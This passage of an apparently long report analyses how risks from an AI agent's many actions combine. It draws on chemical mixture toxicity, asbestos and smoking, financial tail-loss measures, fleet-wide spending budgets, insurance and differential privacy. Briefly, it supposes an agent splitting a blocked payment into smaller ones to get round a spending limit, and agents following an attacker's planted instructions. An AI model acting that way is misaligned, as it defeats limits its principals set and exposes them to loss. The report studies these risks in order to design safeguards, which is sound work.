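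To find out where the rest came from, Li combined the first stage of one model with the second stage of another. On the probing attacks, the average correlation was 0.51 whether the two stages used the same model or different ones, and it disappeared when he shuffled the cases. Some inputs were hard for every model. The beta-factor model would treat this as a shared cause, and the usual remedy is to make safeguards less alike, but using a different model for the second stage would not have reduced the correlation here.

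An assessor who wants to use correlation to justify a total below the sum of the separate risks needs a lot of data. She has to observe at least one run in which both steps fail, because otherwise she cannot rule out that they never fail together. If both fail in a share q of runs, she needs about 3/q runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and Li proves that no other valid method can do much better. If q is 3.7%, she needs about 80 runs. For two of the office agent's actions, each with a 0.1% risk, she needs about 30,000 runs if a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause, and about 3 million if the actions are independent.

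Li's first audit was too small. With 397 test cases for one set of data and 109 for the other, the upper limit he could prove on the whole chain's failure rate averaged 12.4%, which was worse than the 10% obtained by adding the two stages' permitted failure rates. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, the limit fell to 8.6%, though five of the 12 combinations of model and data still did no better than the sum, or only marginally better. He obtained the 8.6% by counting the cases in which at least one stage failed. When he estimated each stage's failures and their overlap separately and combined them, the same cases gave a limit of 9.9%. An assessor with complete records of runs should therefore count the failed runs directly, and estimate the overlap only if she cannot observe all the steps together.

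## How large interactions are in chemical mixtures and in disease

Researchers have recorded agents' failures for only a few years, but toxicologists and epidemiologists have measured combined effects for decades. In most of the chemical mixtures they have tested, dose addition predicts the harmful dose to within a factor of two. Adding the separate effects is less accurate for lung cancer deaths among smokers who also worked with asbestos. In the best-known study, their death rate was 3.5 times the predicted rate, though a later pooled analysis found a much smaller gap.

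### Mixtures built to test each rule

Toxicologists have tested both rules on mixtures whose chemicals either all act alike, as dose addition assumes, or all act on separate targets, as independent action assumes. Altenburger and colleagues (2000), in *Predictability of the toxicity of multiple chemical mixtures to Vibrio fischeri*, combined 16 chemicals that disrupt cells' energy production in the same way, and measured how much the mixture dimmed the glow of a luminous bacterium. Dose addition's prediction of the concentration that halves the glow was off by about 10%, while independent action's was off by a factor of just over three.

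Backhaus and colleagues (2000), in *Predictability of the toxicity of a multiple mixture of dissimilarly acting chemicals*, exposed the same bacterium to chemicals that all act differently. This time independent action predicted the mixture's toxicity very well, while dose addition overestimated it by a factor of less than three. Faust, Altenburger and colleagues (2003), in *Joint algal toxicity of 16 dissimilarly acting chemicals is predictable*, found the same pattern in freshwater algae exposed to 16 biocides with different mechanisms. Dose addition overestimated the toxicity by a factor of 3.2 at most.

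Faust and colleagues also combined the biocides at concentrations estimated to have a 1% effect each, too small to detect separately. Together the biocides had a significant effect, as independent action predicts. Under that rule, 16 effects of 1% each produce a combined effect of 14.9%.

Dose addition and independent action both do worse on mixtures not designed to fit them. Papac Zjačić and colleagues describe a test on 98 mixtures of pesticides and pharmaceuticals in seven biological systems. Independent action alone predicted the results for about 20% of the mixtures, dose addition alone for about 10%, and both rules for another 20%. Neither worked for the remaining half. Most errors were on the safe side, because the mixtures were less toxic than predicted.

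### How often mixtures depart from dose addition

Reviews of such experiments usually compare doses. If dose addition predicts that 10 mg of a mixture will produce a certain effect, but 4 mg is enough, the mixture is 2.5 times as potent as predicted. In her 2014 review, Cedergreen counted a mixture as synergistic only if it was more than twice as potent as predicted, because smaller differences are hard to reproduce. She looked at three groups of chemicals that often occur together in the environment.

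| Mixtures of two chemicals | Number | More than twice as potent as predicted | Within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 194 | 7% | 88% |
| Metals | 21 | 3% | 86% |
| Antifouling compounds | 103 | 26% | 64% |

The figure for metals is very rough, since even one of the 21 mixtures would be nearly 5%. Antifouling compounds keep algae and animals from growing on ships' hulls, and antifouling products usually contain several active ingredients. Cedergreen thinks synergy is common among these compounds because manufacturers look for ingredients that strengthen each other. Of 33 antifouling mixtures with three or four ingredients, 61% were synergistic. Across all three groups, the observed and predicted doses rarely differed by more than a factor of ten.

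Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2020), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, covered many more kinds of chemicals and checked the original researchers' conclusions. They collected 1,220 experiments published between 2007 and early 2018. The original researchers had reported synergy in 24% of them, antagonism in 19% and additivity in 28%, and had reached another conclusion or none in the rest. They had claimed some kind of interaction in 557 experiments, and Martin and colleagues could calculate what dose addition would have predicted for 388 of these.

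In 252 of the 388 (65%), the effective dose was within a factor of two of the prediction. The mixture was more than twice as potent as predicted in 78 cases (20%) and less than half as potent in 58 (15%). The confirmed interactions make up 11% of all 1,220 experiments, and confirmed synergies about 6%.

These shares could be too low. Martin and colleagues could not recalculate 169 of the claims, and they did not recheck most of the experiments that reported additivity. They also had to leave out *potentiation*, in which a chemical that is harmless alone makes another more harmful. But they chose the largest deviation when an experiment offered several, which could make the shares too high.

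The threshold has an even larger effect. If a mixture counts as additive only when the observed dose is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the predicted dose, the additive share of the 388 falls from 65% to 19%. Martin and colleagues rejected this narrower range because ordinary variation between laboratories can exceed it. Such variation is a good reason not to call a small deviation synergy, but it does not show that the deviation is absent or harmless.

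A twofold difference in dose can change the harm by much more than a factor of two. With the invented poison used earlier, a dose d harms a fraction d⁴/(1 + d⁴) of the people exposed. If a mixture is twice as potent as predicted, it harms 50% of people at a dose where the rule predicts 5.9%, and at very low doses it harms 16 times as many as predicted. This mixture would still count as additive in both reviews, because the doses differ by no more than a factor of two. An assessor who reads that interactions are rare should check whether the reviewer measured them in doses or in people harmed.

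The number of synergies also depends on the baseline rule. The original researchers used independent action in 34 of the experiments. Martin and colleagues found 21 synergies in this group with that rule, but only 8 with dose addition, which usually predicts more harm.

### Which mixtures researchers choose to test

The Food Packaging Forum's *Synergistic interaction in real life mixtures might not be so rare* summarizes a 2023 article by Olwenn Martin on how common synergy is. Eight reviews from the previous 30 years had found a more than twofold synergy in about 5% of mixtures. Martin questions whether that figure applies outside the laboratory, since few studies have used representative mixtures. The reviews also share some data. Cedergreen, for example, took her pesticide percentages from an earlier review's database.

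The choice of chemicals and test species can bias the share of synergy in either direction. Researchers often choose chemicals because they suspect synergy, which raises the share, but they usually test them on hardy laboratory species, which may react less than wild ones. Only 6.3% of the experiments that Martin and colleagues collected used concentrations typical of the environment, and about 80% used just two or three chemicals. According to *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, most studies that report synergy used concentrations above typical exposures, though some recent work has found it within the range of human exposure.

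Poorly designed experiments probably inflate the number of claimed interactions. Martin and colleagues rated how easily flaws in each experiment could have produced a false interaction. The original researchers had reported additivity in about 40% of the soundest experiments but only about 6% of the weakest, partly because many of the weakest reached no clear conclusion. Among the 388 recalculated experiments, interactions were also more common in those with a high risk of bias, but that difference could be due to chance.

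### Why some chemicals strengthen others

Synergy among pesticides is concentrated in a few chemical families. About 95% of the synergistic pesticide mixtures in Cedergreen's review contained an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need. Most of these synergies probably arise because one chemical changes how the body processes another:

- Azole fungicides block enzymes that break down many foreign substances. If an animal also takes in a pyrethroid insecticide, it gets rid of the insecticide more slowly and suffers more damage.
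- Many organophosphate insecticides become dangerous only after the body converts them to a more active form. The herbicide atrazine can increase the enzymes that do this. In midge larvae, it made the insecticide chlorpyrifos about four times as toxic.

Some interactions happen before the chemicals enter the body. Zinc pyrithione, an antifouling compound, reacts with copper in the water to form copper pyrithione, which is more toxic.

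Chemical families help identify which pairs might interact, but they are not enough to tell which pairs do. Azoles and cholinesterase blockers also appeared in 48% of the pesticide mixtures that followed dose addition. The frequency of synergy also depends on the species. Papac Zjačić and colleagues report more than twofold synergy in 34% of pesticide mixture experiments on honeybees, compared with Cedergreen's 7% across many species. Synergies above fivefold occurred only when researchers combined azoles with pyrethroids.

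The size of an interaction can depend on which harm researchers measure, even within one animal. Martin and colleagues describe a study in which four chemicals disrupted the sexual development of male rats. The mixture caused genital malformations at a quarter of the predicted dose, but two other signs of disrupted development followed dose addition. The largest synergy they list, a hundredfold effect from five parabens on cultured cells, has weaker support because other researchers tested mixtures containing parabens in comparable systems and reported no departure from addition.

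Toxicologists use the term "funnel hypothesis" for the idea that interactions average out as a mixture grows. Rodea-Palomares and colleagues found some support for it in their data, where mixtures of two chemicals departed furthest from addition. But some larger mixtures remained about twice as potent as predicted, especially at doses with small effects. One explanation is that a single strongly interacting pair can dominate a mixture however many other chemicals it contains. By the same logic, interactions could still affect the risk of an agent's run with 100 actions even if most of those actions are unrelated.

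### Asbestos and smoking

In 1979, Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published a study of deaths among US insulation workers, who handled asbestos. It included 276 deaths from lung cancer, according to the review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. These are the death rates usually quoted from the study, per 100,000 people per year:

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos exposure | 11.3 | 122.6 |
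| Asbestos exposure | 58.4 | 601.6 |

Asbestos alone adds 47.1 deaths to the baseline of 11.3, and smoking alone adds 111.3. If the effects added, the rate for people with both exposures would be 169.7. The actual rate is 3.5 times that. Asbestos alone multiplies the baseline by 5.17, and smoking alone by 10.85. If these relative risks multiplied, the rate would be about 634, only 5% above the actual rate.

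At such low rates, the independence formula gives almost the same figure as adding, so it would not have helped. Multiplying the relative risks makes sense if cancer requires several changes in succession. If one exposure makes the first change five times as likely and the other makes the second ten times as likely, the two changes become 50 times as likely to both occur. The death rates fit this explanation but do not prove it.

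Epidemiologists measure the departure from adding with the *relative excess risk due to interaction* (RERI), which they calculate from the relative risks (RR):

RERI = RR(both) − RR(asbestos only) − RR(smoking only) + 1

The result is 0 if the extra risks add, positive if there is synergy, and negative if there is antagonism. Here it is 53.24 − 5.17 − 10.85 + 1, or about 38. Multiplying this by the baseline rate of 11.3 deaths per 100,000 gives 432 more deaths per 100,000 than if the extra risks simply added, or 72% of all lung cancer deaths among people with both exposures.

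Among people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, the death rate would be 90% lower without smoking and 80% lower without asbestos. These reductions add up to 170% because most of the deaths required both exposures, so removing either one would have prevented them. Removing one ingredient of Willison's lethal trifecta is protective for the same reason.

### Later studies of the same two exposures

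In *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015) pooled 10 case-control studies and 7 cohort studies. Case-control studies compare patients with people without the disease, while cohort studies follow groups of people over time. The case-control studies give odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when a disease is rare.

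| | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Adding predicts | Multiplying predicts | RERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman | 5.17 | 10.85 | 53.2 | 15.0 | 56.1 | 38.2 |
| Ngamwong and colleagues, case-control studies | 1.70 | 5.65 | 8.70 | 6.35 | 9.61 | 2.35 |

Multiplying fits both rows fairly well, but adding is much less wrong for the case-control studies. When relative risks multiply, the RERI equals (RR for asbestos − 1) × (RR for smoking − 1), which is 41 for the insulation workers and 3.3 for the case-control studies. Multiplying risks can therefore make an additive estimate far too low when both exposures are dangerous, but only slightly too low when one of them is weak.

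The cohort studies showed a smaller interaction. Ngamwong and colleagues divided the extra risk from both exposures by the sum of the separate extra risks, which gives 1 if the risks add. The result was 1.44 in the case-control studies but only 1.11 in the cohorts, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.28. The joint relative risk in the cohorts was about half the product of the separate relative risks, and the confidence interval excluded that product.

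One study of insulators supplied 83% of the lung cancer cases in those cohorts. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that in this study, the risks from smoking and asbestos were additive in workers without asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and more than additive in workers with it. A single interaction figure for asbestos would combine the two groups.

Crude measurements also make the comparison less accurate. Most of the case-control studies relied on interviews or questionnaires about people's jobs, and one counted people who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day as non-smokers. Such errors make the baseline group less healthy, which makes the relative risks smaller.

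Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*, had better data on exposure. They combined 14 case-control studies from Europe and Canada, with 16,901 patients and 20,965 controls, and used tens of thousands of workplace measurements to estimate how much asbestos each person had breathed. Among men, the joint effect was more than additive and not detectably different from multiplicative.

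Many single studies are too small to show whether risks add or multiply. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reviews seven studies of asbestos, two of which found no departure from either rule. If both exposures cause cancer, the two rules cannot both be exactly right, so these two studies had too little data to rule out an interaction. Likewise, an assessor who finds no significant interaction in a few hundred runs of an agent has too little data to conclude that there is none.

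### What carries over to agents

Toxicologists' experience supports using a simple rule as a first estimate when exposures are passive and their mechanisms are known. Some of an agent's actions come close to meeting these conditions. For example, if a program makes a fixed list of payments from one account, the amounts add up, and no payment changes the size of the next.

Most agents, however, choose later actions based on what happened earlier. If a spending limit blocks the office agent's payment of $4,000, the agent may split it into two payments of $2,000 or look for another account without a limit. Chemicals can change how a body processes other chemicals, but they do not search for a way around its defenses. Agents can also use earlier results to avoid harm, such as by stopping after an error message, so the interaction could raise or lower the total risk.

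Antifouling paint may be a closer comparison to an agent under attack than a random pair of pollutants, because its makers choose the ingredients for their joint effect. An attacker who writes instructions for an agent to find is also looking for a harmful combination, in this case of actions. Whether the attacker can find one then matters more than what share of all combinations are dangerous.

The experiments also provide very little evidence about sequences. Of the 1,220 that Martin and colleagues collected, more than 99% exposed the organism to all the chemicals at once, and only 0.25%, or about three, tested one exposure after another. Yet timing can reverse an interaction. At high concentrations, azoles block the enzymes that process other chemicals, but Cedergreen reports signs that they can increase the same enzymes at low concentrations or over longer periods. In birds that had first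 received an azole, organophosphates became more toxic. The potentiation that Martin and colleagues had to leave out is just as relevant to agents, since making a folder public is harmless unless an earlier action put a salary file in it.

Cedergreen argues that the number of chemicals usually matters more than synergy. If one chemical makes another four times as harmful, adding three more chemicals of similar strength instead would do as much damage. Likewise, the number of actions an agent takes matters more than interactions between them when those interactions are small. If an earlier action quadruples the risk of one of the office agent's 100 actions, from 0.1% to 0.4%, the sum of the risks rises only from 10% to 10.3%. Even a tenfold increase would raise it only to 10.9%. But if the earlier action is reading an attacker's instructions, the risk of the next message might rise to 50%,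 and the sum to 59.9%. Synergies above tenfold are rare in the chemical reviews, but nobody has established a similar limit for agents.

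## Financial loss

Financial losses are easier to add than any other harm because they share a unit. Two losses of $10,000 leave a company $20,000 poorer, but nobody can say how many leaked records equal one deleted database. Expected financial losses therefore add exactly, as they did for the office agent, but an unusually bad run is more likely to bankrupt a company than an average one.

### Fifty purchases

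Suppose an agent places 50 orders in one run, and each order has a 2% chance of losing $10,000, for example because the supplier never delivers. Each order has an expected loss of $200, so the run has an expected loss of $10,000, whether or not the failures are independent.

If the orders fail independently, a loss of $100,000 or more requires at least ten failures, which happens about once in 20 million runs. Suppose instead that all 50 orders fail together or not at all because they share one trigger, such as a false report of a shortage that sends the agent to a fraudulent supplier. The run then has a 2% chance of losing $500,000 and a 98% chance of losing nothing. This makes a loss of at least $100,000 about 400,000 times as likely, although the average loss is the same.

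Even a weak shared cause produces nearly all the very large losses. If the shared trigger accounts for only a tenth of each order's 2% risk, about one run in 500 still loses $500,000. An assessor who tests the orders one at a time finds the same 2% failure rate however much of that risk is shared.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks usually describe large losses with one of two figures. *Value at risk* is the amount that losses stay within in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk, is the standard name for tail loss, the average loss in the worst cases. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, apply both to chains of AI agents. For a loss L and a worst share α, the definitions are:

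VaR = the smallest amount q for which P(L ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

ES = the average of L over the worst share α of cases

With α at 5%, the 50 orders give these results:

| How the orders fail | Expected loss | Chance of losing $100,000 or more | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in one run | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Independently | $10,000 | 1 in 20 million | $30,000 | about $34,300 |
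| All from one trigger | $10,000 | 2% | $0 | $200,000 |

The most dangerous arrangement has the lowest value at risk. With one trigger, 98% of runs lose nothing, so the loss that 95% of runs stay within is zero. Expected shortfall includes the disaster because it averages the worst 5% of runs, which are the 2% that lose $500,000 and another 3% that lose nothing. Lowering α from 5% to 1% would raise the value at risk from zero to $500,000.

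Adding up the value at risk of each part of a combined position can also understate the risk of the whole. Suppose two investments each have a 4% chance of losing $1,000 and never both fail. Each has a value at risk of zero at the 95% level, so the sum is zero. But the pair loses $1,000 in 8% of cases, so its value at risk is $1,000. The expected shortfall of each investment is $800, for a sum of $1,600, while the pair's is only $1,000. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) gives a two-investment example with the same shortfalls, and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* notes that such investments could be two risky bonds that never default together.

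In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues set out four properties that a good measure of risk should have. One of them, *subadditivity*, means that the risk of a combination is never greater than the sum of the separate risks. Expected shortfall is subadditive, but value at risk is not. An assessor can therefore add the expected shortfalls of an agent's separate actions to get an upper limit on the run's expected shortfall, however the actions depend on each other, just as the union bound lets her add probabilities. Each of the 50 orders has an expected shortfall of $4,000, so the limit is $200,000, which is exactly the figure for the shared trigger. If the orders are independent, this limit is nearly six times too high. Adding the orders' values at risk gives zero, which is too low even for independent orders.

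Researchers disagree about how much this defect matters. *Expected Shortfall*, which proposes that measure as an alternative to value at risk, argues that no sensible definition of risk could violate subadditivity. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, found that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and saw no reason to abandon it on this ground alone. Their finding offers little reassurance about agents, because a small chance of a large fixed loss is the kind of risk that causes the failure in the example.

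Value at risk can still give a valid limit if the assessor first divides α among the parts, as Shabadi and Alur do with the union bound. Suppose one agent loses more than $3,000 in 1% of runs, and the next loses more than $5,000 in 4%. At least 95% of runs then stay within both amounts, and so within $8,000 in total. The method suits short chains better than long ones. Dividing 5% among 50 orders leaves 0.1% for each, and at that level each order's value at risk is the full $10,000. The limit for the run is then $500,000, which is the most it could lose.

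Shabadi and Alur use the largest loss in the chain rather than the total because they study violations of safety, fairness and privacy. They consider the total the natural choice for costs.

### Losses as a share of one balance

Percentage losses can't simply be added when each applies to the remaining balance. If a trading agent starts with $100,000 and loses 10% ten times, each loss multiplies the balance by 0.9, which leaves $34,868. Adding the percentages would give a total loss of 100%. Adding can also underestimate the loss when there are gains. A 50% gain followed by a 50% loss turns $100,000 into $75,000, even though the percentages sum to zero.

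Dependence now affects even the average. Suppose the agent starts with $100,000 and makes two trades in a row with its whole balance, each equally likely to gain or lose 20%. If the trades are independent, the average final balance is $100,000. If they always go the same way, the agent ends with $144,000 or $64,000, an average of $104,000. If they always go opposite ways, it ends with $96,000 every time. An assessor who knows only the average result of each trade therefore cannot calculate the average result of both, although she could if the losses were fixed amounts.

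### One limit for a fleet of purchasing agents

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 agents that buy supplies at the same time, each for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000. The company accepts a total exposure of $250,000 per trading day, where exposure means residual loss, the part of a purchase's price that the company cannot recover through refunds or other remedies. On average, it recovers 75% of the price.

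During the day, an alert about a supplier's rising prices makes it reasonable for every agent to buy at once. The alert lasts 50 of the simulation's 1,000 time steps, and during it each agent has a 5% chance per step of proposing a purchase, instead of the usual 0.05%. The fleet therefore proposes about 125 purchases during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the day.

When the company checked each purchase separately and nobody tracked the total, every purchase passed, but the fleet exceeded the total limit in all 300 simulated runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With the same limit, ten agents stayed within it, 200 agents reached 9.7 times the limit, and 1,000 agents reached 48 times. The total is almost exactly proportional to the number of agents, each of which adds about 5% of the limit. The alert makes every agent buy more, but the growth from 2.4 to 48 times the limit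 is additive.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose tracking that total. Like the additive cap that Sahoo proposed for military drones, their budget covers a whole group of agents, but it counts each purchase by how much money it may lose. Before a purchase goes through, software outside the agents' control reserves 52% of its price, because the residual loss exceeds that share only 5% of the time. The software blocks any purchase that would take the total over $250,000. With this budget, no run exceeded the limit, and the average exposure was 48% of it.

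The budget made the fleet safer but let through only 14% of the purchases proposed during the alert, and once it was used up, routine orders had to wait too. Stopping the fleet only after observed losses reached the limit worked less well than the budget. Even with instant information, losses ended 3% above the limit, and with a 50-step delay they reached 2.2 times the limit, because the agents had already committed the money.

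### Charging too little and charging too much

The budget depends on accurate charges, and charges that are too low are harder to notice than charges that are too high. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the charges at half the correct amount, 32% of runs exceeded the limit without any warning. When they set them at four times the correct amount, the fleet could complete only 5% of its proposed purchases by value. That is also a serious failure, but the company would notice it on the first day and could lower the charges.

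The average residual loss is 25% of the price, almost the same as half the correct charge (26%). If a budget charged each purchase its expected loss, losses would therefore exceed the limit in roughly a third of runs. A company that wants to stay within a limit has to charge more than the average loss, because actual losses are above average in many runs.

Adding up correct charges worked as long as recoveries were independent. The researchers then made the alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if many buyers tried to cancel orders with the same supplier. The budget still charged 52% of the price, but purchases made during the alert now lost 75% on average, and 59% of runs exceeded the limit while the recorded total was still within it. A full budget of $250,000 allows purchases worth about $481,000. If the agents made all of these during the alert, the company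 would lose about $361,000.

Raising the charges during the alert solves the problem only if the company reacts almost at once. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never raising the charges. The agents act on the alert faster than the company can recognize it, so it may have to set high charges in advance for any purchases that could share a trigger.

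To find out whether real agents act together in this way, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined public records of agent runs. One set came from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service tasks. They took 165 tasks with at least three attempts each and treated the attempts at each task as a fleet of agents in the same situation. The agents' choice of outside action, such as a payment or a deletion, depended on the task far more than chance could explain, so shared context leads separate agents to the same action. But agents with the same task should act alike, since any competent agent will issue a refund that the customer is due. A company would still need to know whether the losses from these correlated actions are also correlated.

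### Agents that share a model

The simulated fleet had a common trigger because its agents watched the same supplier. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee, examines a more general common factor, the language model that many agents run on. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. Their monograph is theoretical, and they describe all its numerical parameters as illustrative, so it can show which kinds of risk add up but not how large those risks are.

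Nagaraj and Lee start from a formula that banks use for loans and adapt it to a single agent:

Expected harm ≈ chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

*Reach* is the amount of money, or the number of accounts or systems, that the action can affect. For a whole run, the first factor follows the independence formula, which is close to a sum for rare events. In the later model, where harm accumulates in continuous time, the product of the three factors reappears as the limit for rare events. Adding the risks is therefore a good approximation in this theory as long as harmful events are rare and independent.

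Multiplying the averages of the three factors is safe only if the factors do not rise together. One event can make a harmful action more likely, reduce the chance of recovery and extend the action's reach. In one simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. The alert that both triggered purchases and cut recoveries is a similar case.

They then ask what happens as a fleet grows. Each agent has a loss of its own, and a fault in the shared model can also add a loss of size M to every agent, with probability p. In a very large fleet, the agents' own losses average out to a constant μ, but the shared loss does not. If p is no greater than α, the expected shortfall *per agent* approaches:

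ES per agent → M × p/α + μ

For the 50 purchases under one trigger, M is $10,000, p is 2%, α is 5% and μ is zero, so the expected shortfall is $4,000 per purchase, 20 times the expected loss of $200. It would be the same for 5,000 purchases. If the purchases are independent, the expected shortfall per purchase is about $690 for 50 purchases and $240 for 5,000, and approaches $200 as the number grows. A company can reduce its relative risk by spreading its money over more independent purchases, but adding more agents that run on the same model does not reduce the relative risk from that model.

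Using several models is a partial remedy because it removes faults specific to one model, but Li found that some inputs are hard for every model, so different models can still fail together. Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents may also respond to each other, which can link their failures even when they use different models.

### Agents that defer to one another

Suppose each agent passes on a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others, for example by copying their purchases. The total is then no longer a sum of separate contributions, because every contribution depends on the total. Nagaraj and Lee look for a *fixed point*, a level of harm that is consistent with itself. If s is the average harm without any copying, the average harm x with copying satisfies:

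x = s + λx, so x = s/(1 − λ)

With an average loss of $200 per agent and λ at 0.5, copying adds $100, copying the copies adds $50, the next round adds $25, and so on until the average reaches $400. The expected shortfall of a large fleet also doubles. With λ at 0.9, both figures would be ten times what they are without copying.

A constant λ only magnifies risks that the agents already share. If their own losses are independent, a large fleet has a higher average loss but still no unusually bad days. Such days can occur if agents defer to each other more under stress. Suppose each agent would lose an average of $200 a day without copying, and λ is normally 0.2 but rises to 0.8 on the worst 2% of days. The fleet then loses $250 per agent on a normal day and $1,000 on a bad one, even if every agent runs on a different model. The expected daily loss is $265 per agent, and the expected shortfall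 for the worst 5% of days is $550.

Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that λ rises under stress, but nobody has tested this. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models replaced the finance professionals of an earlier study of herding. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the people. But when instructed to maximize profit, the models began to follow others where doing so was profitable. A company may therefore have some control over λ through the instructions it gives its models.

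### Losses that a reserve cannot repair

A bank holds capital to absorb losses larger than it expects. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no equivalent of capital for most harm from agents. Capital works because losses and the reserve are both measured in money, a dollar can cover a loss from any source, and later income can replace lost money. A reserve cannot, for example, make stolen data secret again.

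The paper derives a minimum tail loss for irreversible harm in a fleet. Adding agents does not dilute this minimum, and detecting the harm afterwards does not reduce it. A company can lower it by removing the agents' ability to take the harmful action, or by reducing the share of agents exposed to the common fault. Halving either the exposed share or the extra risk created by the fault halves the shared part of the loss. If agents can persuade each other, the company can also limit which of them may communicate.

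The conclusion about detection follows from the assumption that checks come too late to stop an irreversible action, so it doesn't apply when a person reviews a payment before the agent sends it. Nagaraj and Lee also list irrevocable payments among the harms that a reserve cannot undo. But the company can replace the money from its reserve, so the comparison with capital still holds for purely financial losses.

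### Insurance for an agent's actions

Insurers have to price these risks. The simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) builds a premium from the expected loss, an extra charge for losses under stress, and expenses. The expected loss is a sum over the agent's actions, but the extra charge depends on how the losses coincide. The customer bears losses up to a *deductible*, and the simulated insurer pays a share of the losses above it, up to a limit.

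With a deductible, dependence changes even the insurer's average cost. Suppose a policy covers the run of 50 purchases, with a deductible of $50,000 and a maximum payment of $250,000. If the purchases are independent, the insurer pays about $5 per run on average. If one trigger determines whether they all go wrong, the insurer pays $5,000 on average, although the customer's expected loss is $10,000 in both cases.

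Another approach, described in Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026), is to price every action before it happens. Software compares each proposed action with a fixed, safer alternative, such as a draft for a person to approve. It calculates a conservative charge for the difference and allows the action only if the remaining reserve covers that charge. Across four test environments, the reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority to act ranged from 289 to 6,457 units.

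Two of Chen's categories show the limits of pricing each action separately. Payments up to a set cap count as approved in advance and carry no charge, so a series of small payments can add up without using any of the reserve. Chen cites a companion paper for a proof that splitting an action brings no advantage within one insured unit, but a run may contain many small payments that did not come from splitting a larger one. Commitments to outsiders, such as a contract with a supplier, go to a person, because Chen holds that no budget can price reversing an obligation to a third party.

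Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use records of what agents did, where companies used them and what their customers stood to lose to try to estimate the loss figures that insurance contracts need. Such records can help an insurer price one policy more accurately, but the insurer also has to consider whether many policies could lead to claims at the same time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), many of whom work in the insurance industry, call this *accumulation risk* in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could lead to claims from many customers. Trout and colleagues point out that suppliers offer several models that fail in different ways, and that most developers keep a backup from another supplier, which helps if a model stops working. A backup helps less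 if the model keeps running but makes bad purchases, because nothing prompts the developer to switch.

Trout and colleagues say that insurers currently manage accumulation risk by excluding some shared failures and keeping policy limits low, in the tens of millions of dollars. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 2% chance of losing $500,000 in a year. It expects losses of $1 million, but if all the companies depend on one model, it could face $50 million in claims at once. With a limit of $100,000 per company, it would owe at most $10 million, even if all 100 companies had losses at once. Each company that lost the full $500,000 would bear the other $400,000 itself.

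## Privacy leakage

Researchers measure privacy leakage in several ways, and the measure determines how leakage from separate disclosures combines. If they limit how much one person's data can change what a system publishes, the limits for separate releases add. If they count the people who fit a description, each new detail multiplies the count by a fraction. If they ask whether an outsider can work out a particular secret, the answer may depend entirely on which disclosures the outsider can combine.

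### A privacy budget that adds

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees lets the office agent answer statistical questions about health insurance claims. The agent tells a manager that 41 employees claimed for a heart condition, and later that 40 employees other than Anna did. The manager can learn almost nothing about Anna from either count alone, but can work out from the difference that she has a heart condition.

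*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to every answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, describe the idea as making sure that the likely outputs barely change when one record enters or leaves the data. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. For any possible output, and with the two sides of the comparison in either order:

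P(output with Anna's record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it)

At an ε of 0.1, Anna's record can make an answer at most 10.5% more likely. A manager who thought there was a 1% chance that she had claimed for a heart condition could raise that estimate to at most 1.1%. To achieve this, the standard method for counts adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. The manager might see 52 and 29 instead of 41 and 40, which is still useful in a company of 5,000, but the same noise would make the answer useless for a team of seven.

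Repeated questions wear the protection away. If the manager asks for the same count 100 times and each answer has fresh noise, the average of the answers has a standard deviation of only 1.4. The *basic composition theorem* therefore adds the limits:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

For 100 releases at 0.1 each, the total is 10, even if the manager chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. A total of 10 offers hardly any protection, because it allows the manager's odds to change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That could take the manager from 1% to more than 99% certainty about Anna.

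Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan found a better limit for long series. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) presents it as an improvement on basic summing. The *advanced composition theorem* accepts a small probability δ (delta) that the limit fails, and in return gives:

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

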